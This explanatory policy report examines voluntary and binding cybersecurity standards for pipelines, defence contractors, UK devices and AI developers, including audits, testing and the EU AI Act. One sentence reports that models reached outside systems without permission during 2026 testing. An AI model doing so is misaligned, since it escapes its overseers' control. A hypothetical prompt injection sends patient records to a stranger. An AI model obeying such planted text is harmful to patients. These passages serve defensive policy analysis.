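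TSA's first binding directive took effect on 28 May, three weeks after the attack. It required operators of critical pipelines to report incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour, and compare their practices with the guidelines. They also had to plan how to close any gaps, according to a notice in the Federal Register. In July, a further directive required specific protections, a plan for keeping the pipeline running during an attack, and a yearly outside review of the system's design. TSA used emergency powers, which let it act without asking for public comment, according to another Federal Register notice.

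TSA's speed led to some July requirements that operators found too rigid for pipeline equipment. Within months, TSA issued a revision that its parent department, DHS, said provided "additional flexibility". A more thorough rewrite in 2022 let operators propose their own ways of reaching the required outcomes. By May 2025 the July directive had reached version F. According to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), this version requires operators to identify their critical computer systems, separate their networks, control access and monitor continuously.

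The directives are still temporary, and TSA has to keep renewing them. TSA (2024) proposed a permanent rule for pipelines and railways, but the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) still described it as a proposal in June 2026, five years after the attack.

PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* reports TSA's estimate that one set of paperwork under the directives will take about 100 operators 80,231 hours a year, or roughly 800 hours each. There seems to be no public estimate of how many attacks the directives have stopped. They did quickly settle who had to act, because an operator can no longer avoid the requirements by deciding that it has no critical facilities.

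### US defence contractors

NIST published SP 800-171 in 2015 for organisations outside the government that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The version the Department of Defense has used contains 110 requirements, such as limiting who can log in and recording what they do. The department used its contracts to require companies holding this information to comply by the end of 2017.

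This standard was therefore never entirely voluntary. But contractors in effect confirmed their compliance by accepting the contract, and for years hardly anyone checked. In 2018 news reports revealed that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes of data about submarine warfare from a navy contractor. The department's inspector general examined a small group of contractors in 2019 and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. Some had weak passwords or no second login check.

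That year the department decided to create a certification programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). While it worked on the details, it required contractors to report a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it doesn't meet, and the lowest possible score is −203.

One legal case shows how wrong those scores could be. According to the US Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was −142, but it didn't correct the figure for almost a year. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had misled the government. One case can't show how common such errors were, but the department couldn't have detected this one from the reported scores alone.

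CMMC has three levels.

| Level | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The company, every year |
| 2 | The 110 in SP 800-171 | An accredited outside assessor every three years, or the company itself for some contracts |
| 3 | The same 110 and 24 more | The government, every three years |

The department began adding CMMC to new contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mostly requiring self-assessment. Under its timetable, outside assessments become a common condition a year later, and the programme applies in full from November 2028. The department expected almost 77,000 companies to need an outside assessment at level 2, and estimated that this would cost a small company a little over $100,000 every three years. That figure excludes the cost of the security controls, because contractors should have had them since 2017.

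It is too early to know whether CMMC has reduced thefts. Even if it improves security, it could reduce competition for the department's contracts if small and medium-sized suppliers leave because they can't protect the data. An association of defence contractors told ONCD that inconsistent requirements keep businesses of this size out of the market.

### Consumer devices in the UK

In October 2016, attackers used malware called Mirai to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other household devices, and flooded an internet company with traffic until many popular websites became unreachable. Mirai got in by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. Two years later, the British government published a voluntary code of practice for makers of connected devices. The most urgent of its 13 guidelines, listed first, were to stop using default passwords, give people a way to report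 security flaws, and keep software up to date.

Unusually, researchers could measure how many companies followed part of the code, because anyone can check whether a manufacturer's website offers a way to report flaws. Surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, checked more than 300 manufacturers worldwide. About 10% had a public policy on reporting flaws in 2018, 13% in 2019 and 27% in 2022. A company can meet this guideline with a web page and someone to read the messages, so fewer companies may well have followed the harder guidelines.

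Even the modest rise after 2019 is weak evidence that a voluntary approach works. The government announced in January 2020 that it would legislate, so manufacturers knew a law was coming.

Parliament passed the law in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 April 2024. It covers the same three subjects as the first three guidelines and leaves the other ten voluntary. Companies can't sell a device with a universal or easily guessed password, and they must explain how to report a flaw. The requirement on updates is weaker than the code's, because a manufacturer must state how long it will provide them but the law sets no minimum. The regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

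The law is easy to enforce because an inspector can check all three duties by looking at a device and its maker's website. Its effect on attacks is hard to measure, because older devices remain in homes for years and foreign manufacturers may have changed their products to meet other countries' rules. No published study seems to have separated the British law's effect from these factors.

### A useful trial or a costly delay?

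Supporters of voluntary standards can argue that these periods were trials in which industry and government worked out the text that later became law. Critics can reply that each trial delayed protection, sometimes until after a disaster.

| Case | Voluntary or unchecked period | What ended it | How much of the text became binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, cybersecurity only | 2003 to 2008 | A blackout that no attacker caused | Most of the subjects, with additions |
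| Pipelines | 2011 to 2021 | A ransomware attack | Little at first, beyond a self-assessment against the guidelines |
| Defence contractors | End of 2017 to late 2025 | Thefts and failed audits | All 110 requirements |
| UK devices | 2018 to 2024 | Low uptake | Three of 13 subjects, one in a weaker form |

The British case best fits the idea of a useful trial. The government published a code, watched what companies did, and made the most urgent and easily checked parts compulsory without waiting for another attack like Mirai. But the law came five and a half years after the code, and in the meantime shops went on selling devices with default passwords.

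Pipelines are the clearest case of harmful delay. TSA already had the legal power to act, and GAO had described the programme's faults more than two years before the attack. TSA's repeated revisions of its July directive show that the voluntary trial hadn't produced a text that was ready to use.

The other two cases support both views. NERC's reliability rules stayed voluntary for decades while blackouts with similar causes recurred, which looks like delay. Its cybersecurity standard had a much shorter trial and became binding without a comparable cyberattack, largely because Congress was already acting on reliability. For defence contractors, the trial produced a text that the department could use unchanged. By 2019, however, the department had good evidence that self-attestation didn't work, yet it took six more years to start putting certification into contracts.

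A delay does harm only if the binding rule would have worked, and there is no good evidence on that in any of the four cases. An earlier pipeline rule might have achieved little while TSA had one person to enforce it. A second login check would probably have kept the criminals out of Colonial's systems, but an earlier rule might not have required one.

The most useful difference between the British and pipeline cases is that Britain measured uptake. Within a year of publishing its code, it had a figure and could decide that it was too low. TSA didn't know whether operators followed its advice, so it had little reason to change its approach until fuel deliveries stopped. Under H.R. 9363, the AI centre's director does not have to publish the findings on adoption, so Congress might find it harder than the British government did to tell when a voluntary period had gone on long enough.

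American water utilities may be the next industry whose voluntary security standards become law. In the summer of 2026, utilities in at least seven states reported cyber incidents, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation*. Two bills are now before Congress. One would let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate the utilities' cybersecurity directly, and the other would copy the electricity industry's arrangement, in which the industry writes the standards and a federal agency approves them.

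## Why would an AI developer follow a voluntary standard, and who checks?

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to meet a security standard, and H.R. 9363 would not change that. Developers may still have reasons to follow one: a government buyer may require it, a state law may reward it, an insurer may charge less, or a court may use the standard to judge whether they took reasonable care. In Europe, following a standard may become the easiest way to comply with the AI Act. In late 2026, most of these incentives do little for security, either because they are tied to a framework that no developer can fail or because few people can check a developer's claims.

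### Government purchasing

Federal agencies generally buy cloud services only from suppliers authorised by FedRAMP, a programme that checks a service against controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. A developer that wants those customers has a strong reason to secure its accounts, networks and logs. But few of the controls concern AI itself, so a chatbot that anyone can jailbreak could still be authorised. NIST's planned overlays would add AI to the catalogue.

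The Department of Defense may go further. The defence authorisation act for 2026 directed it to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning, tampering and theft, and to build on existing schemes such as CMMC. The requirements will affect developers only once they appear in contracts, which took about six years for CMMC.

A large buyer can also use its bargaining power for purposes other than security. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report that contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down early in 2026 over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. A developer that can lose a contract over such disputes, however good its security, has somewhat less reason to spend money on security to win one.

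### State laws that refer to standards

Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, compares five states that have written outside AI standards into their laws. They do it in quite different ways.

| State | Role of outside standards | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | A company that complies with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, or a similar one, gets a legal defence | In force |
| California | Large developers of the most advanced models must publish whether and how far they use such standards | In force |
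| New York | Developers must disclose how they handle such standards | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Montana | Organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure must have a risk framework that considers such standards | In force |
| Colorado | Users of certain AI systems had to follow NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, and got a defence in return | Replaced by a new law |

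The Texas defence gives companies little reason to improve their security. It applies to cases the state's attorney general brings under that law, which mostly prohibits deliberate abuses, such as building AI to encourage self-harm. The framework also contains almost no requirements that a company could fail to meet.

California's law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and unauthorised modification, and forbids them from misleading the public about whether they follow their own plans. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a developer could honestly describe weak security and still comply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies covered, those with revenue just over $500 million.

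Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would give developers more protection in exchange for more evidence. According to Fryc, the bills would shield developers from product-liability claims if they tested and audited their systems in line with industry best practice and gave the attorney general a data sheet that included red-team results. This defence would reward testing rather than paperwork alone, but the attorney general's office would need someone who could understand the results.

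### Negligence

A court might consider a voluntary standard even if no statute mentions it. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a referral letter, and the hospital's AI assistant sends patient records to a stranger. A patient who sues the assistant's supplier for negligence has to show that the supplier failed to take reasonable care. Her lawyers could point out that published guidance had warned about prompt injection for years and recommended restricting what an assistant can send. The supplier could reply that it had followed that guidance.

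Fryc argues that courts' interest in industry standards is turning NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 into "de facto legal requirements", but the two decisions quoted on the standard of care support only the more modest conclusion that a court may admit voluntary guidelines as evidence without treating them as decisive. Those decisions involved a school district and a cruise line, and neither concerned AI.

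Following a standard doesn't guarantee protection from a lawsuit. In a well-known 1932 American case, a court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, although most other tugs lacked them too. Fryc cites cases in which manufacturers met industry standards but still faced punitive damages, for instance because they knew about a remaining danger and didn't warn anyone.

### Choi's "un-standards"

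*NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) argues that courts and legislatures can't use NIST's documents to tell careful developers from careless ones, though those that rely on NIST assume they can. Choi calls the documents "un-standards" because a standard normally makes practice more uniform, and these frameworks accept a wide range of practices.

Choi explains this through NIST's history. In 1965 Congress gave the agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards, the job of writing uniform computing standards for the federal government. It published only 27 in the first ten years, many of them on simple matters such as magnetic tape, punch cards and codes for counties. A new standard took about three years to develop, or five with an outside industry group. NIST issued 97 more over the following decade but has since withdrawn nearly all of them. When a series of cyberattacks drew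 it back to computing, it produced voluntary risk frameworks instead of uniform standards.

Choi draws two lessons from this history. The first is that there may be no single "reasonable" way to develop software that courts could hold everyone to. The second is that lawmakers shouldn't expect a central agency to settle who is liable, since the government's own standards experts gave up on uniform rules for software. A state that makes the framework a legal defence is in effect letting companies govern themselves, even if its legislators think they are doing the opposite.

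There is still a good case for flexible frameworks, and Choi accepts part of it by urging lawmakers to allow for the variety in the field. A hospital, a start-up and a company training the most advanced models face different attackers and have different budgets. Detailed rules also go out of date, as the electricity industry's password rule did. A framework can at least get a company to list its risks and put somebody in charge of them.

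The historical argument applies less to parts of security that a computer can check exactly. Most of NIST's surviving federal standards concern cryptography, and people worldwide use AES, its 2001 encryption standard. Model signing is much like encryption because a signature either matches or doesn't. Resistance to jailbreaks is closer to general software quality, which NIST never managed to standardise. So lawmakers could reasonably refer to an exact standard for signing and a more flexible one for robustness.

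### Insurance

An insurer could charge lower premiums to companies with good security, or refuse to cover companies without it. In principle, this needs no law or court. The insurer loses money when its customers get hacked, so it has a reason to check that they follow the standard.

The AI insurance market is still new. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Specialist insurers have started to offer the excluded cover. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, published its own security and safety standard for AI agents in 2025 and links insurance to certification.

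A sensible insurance discount depends on how many claims the standard prevents. If certification cut the yearly chance of a $5 million claim from 2% to 1%, it would save the insurer $50,000 a year on average, which might not pay for one serious round of adaptive testing. Nobody has good figures on how much certification reduces AI claims. Even for Cyber Essentials, the size of the benefit is still unsettled after years of insurance claims.

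### The EU's harmonised standards

European law gives standards more force. Under the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must address threats including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act doesn't set a minimum level of protection against any of these threats.

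Harmonised standards should fill that gap. The European Commission requests them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and cites the finished ones in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may use another method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ETSI's EN 304 223 gives this advantage, even though EN 304 223 is a full European Standard.

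The standards bodies missed their first, April 2025 deadline and later aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as well.

| Duties on | Original date | Date with the postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 |
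| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

EU negotiators provisionally agreed to the delay, but two months before the August 2026 deadline it had not yet become law, according to Enterprise DNA, a business training company. Even on the standards bodies' faster plan, the Commission would still have to cite the standards once they were finished. The presumption of conformity therefore mainly gives developers a reason to prepare.

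Once the duties apply, most developers of high-risk systems will assess themselves. Outside bodies will mainly check AI in products that already need their approval, which would usually include a system that looks for fractures in X-rays.

A different part of the Act matters more for the companies that build the largest general-purpose models. Since August 2025, it has required them to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models. Until harmonised standards exist, they can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The Act lets the Commission fine these developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so this is probably the strongest legal incentive they face anywhere.

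### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The US government instead asks developers for early access to their models. President Trump signed the executive order for this less than two weeks after declining to sign a very similar one. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was to shorten the government's access from 90 days to 30.

The text in the Federal Register sets out the following process:

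1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how capable a model is at advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on counts.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
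5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to partners, and the public may wait longer. *Trump ai executive order* (techyes, 2026), an online news item, instead describes them as coming before public release.

The order also states that this section of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The government keeps any powers it has under other laws, so the order does not rule out all compulsion. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine raises the possibility that officials could use the review to win concessions from developers.

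Some critics think developers already have little choice. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer, and that the programme is "voluntary" in name only. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. After that, a developer may well think it unwise to refuse an invitation. But fear of the government is a reason to cooperate with whatever officials want, which may not be better security.

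### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

The White House finished the testing framework by its early August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only selected companies knew the details. On 9 September, a group of advocates asked the president to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

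Officials have a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. That reason hardly applies to the rules about who takes part, how long a review lasts and what happens after a bad result. A standard is a published document, so the framework isn't a standard while these rules stay secret, and a hospital can't ask its supplier to follow it.

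NIST's centre for AI has separate testing agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share models with it, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to techyes. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that these tests focus on national security risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and the centre's expertise will probably also contribute to reviews under the order.

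Both sets of tests mainly measure what a model can do and don't show whether its developer meets a security standard. Suppose one company keeps a mediocre model on a badly protected server, and another keeps a model that is very good at hacking in a heavily guarded building. The first model would score low and might never count as a covered frontier model, even though it would be easy to steal. The second would get all the attention. The results still help a company decide how strong an attacker to plan for, but somebody else has to check whether its protection is good enough.

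Government testers sometimes find ordinary security flaws. In 2025 the centre found two in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that would have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A voluntary agreement can evidently improve security when testers look for weaknesses as well as abilities.

### Can the government verify what developers claim?

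In September 2026, *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026) reported on a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The survey, of people who work in national security, contains some evidence for the headline, but less than the headline suggests.

The institute invited 350 people, found through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July. About 87% had worked for the US government, half of them for ten years or more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who already see AI as an important policy issue may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported the project.

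The finding on verification comes from optional written answers to a question about what the national security community most fails to understand about AI. Some respondents wrote that the government invests too little in testing, has no independent process for evaluating systems and can't reliably measure the most advanced models. Others worried that officials without technical skills depend on the industry they are supposed to assess. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues present this as a shared concern but don't report how many people raised it.

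Most respondents probably had no direct experience of the government's AI testing. Only 9% of those with government experience, or about nine people, had served in the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. The respondents also answered before the White House finished its framework. Their view is worth taking seriously because they would have to rely on such tests, but it doesn't measure what the testers can do.

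Respondents thought testing was worthwhile. When they rated ways to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, 74% gave model testing and evaluation a four or five out of five, a higher share than for any other approach.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish some information about their security, but rarely enough for an outsider to check it. For example, when Anthropic strengthened its protection of model weights in May 2025, it announced more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It also said it was not trying to stop the most capable state attackers. A buyer can learn a good deal about Anthropic's intentions from this but can't tell whether the limits work.

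In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had reached outside systems without permission during testing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reviewed that summer's disclosures, noted how much three reports varied in detail and rigour, and asked what a standard form should contain. Companies that describe similar failures differently are hard to compare, and the one that reveals the most may look the worst.

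The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong, since American and British government testers have examined several models, but it is much closer to the truth for security practices than for models' behaviour.

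On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the rest. The controls should cover dangerous abilities and stop models from breaking into other systems.

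The accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord could still matter a good deal if the auditors publish what they find, because skipping an audit would embarrass a company that had promised one in front of the president. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may give the auditors something more definite to check.

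### Three ways to check an AI developer

| | Self-declaration | Outside audit | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker can see | Everything, but outsiders get only a summary | Staff, records and systems within the agreed scope | Mainly the model and its safeguards |
| Who chooses the checker | The developer checks itself | Usually the developer | The government, if the developer takes part |
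| Best use | Facts that anyone can confirm, such as published hashes | Access to weights, training records and approval of changes | Dangerous abilities, jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| What it may miss | Faults the developer overlooks or would rather not mention | Faults outside the agreed scope | Careless staff, weak access controls and poor records |

Who should check compliance depends on the subject. Model signing hardly needs an auditor, because customers' own software can check the signatures. But if a standard requires two people to approve each change to prevent tampering by an insider, only somebody inside the company can see whether they really do.

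Outside audits also have the problem that critics found in Common Criteria, where vendors choose and pay the laboratories that judge them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund AI evaluators and keep them independent. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to developers, evaluators would gain nothing by being lenient. The clearinghouse would need funding, and a levy on developers would probably require a law.

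Public tests would reduce the need for trust. Jake Taylor, who set up NIST's AI centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's capacity to check them. He calls for standardised testing tools that anyone can use. Public tests would work best alongside secret or adaptive ones.

### Should the checks be compulsory?

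In October 2026, US senators called for federal standards and independent testing of AI. According to EY, a draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo third-party audits, report incidents and publish transparency reports, and would protect whistleblowers.

The main argument for a mandate is that the developers with the weakest security have the least reason to volunteer. A law would also stay in force if White House policy changed, whereas a later president could cancel the June order in a day. And it could require incident reports from companies whether or not they had adopted a standard.

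Opponents of a mandate also have good arguments. The June order warns against stifling innovation with burdensome rules. Nobody can reliably show that a model has no backdoor, so a law that demanded such proof would produce paperwork but do little for security. Large companies can absorb the cost of audits much more easily than smaller competitors. A regulator also needs skilled staff, and if the survey's respondents are right that the government lacks them, a mandate might leave it approving claims it can't assess.

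These objections are much stronger against rules about results than against rules about disclosure. A law could require developers to report break-ins and give accredited auditors access without setting a maximum jailbreak rate. Incident reports are useful even when nobody has agreed on the best defence.

The 42 respondents who answered the survey's cybersecurity questions, most of them specialists in that field, were similarly divided. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 93% wanted some regulatory standard, but only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. Another 36% preferred a mix of federal and sector rules, and 31% wanted each sector to have its own.
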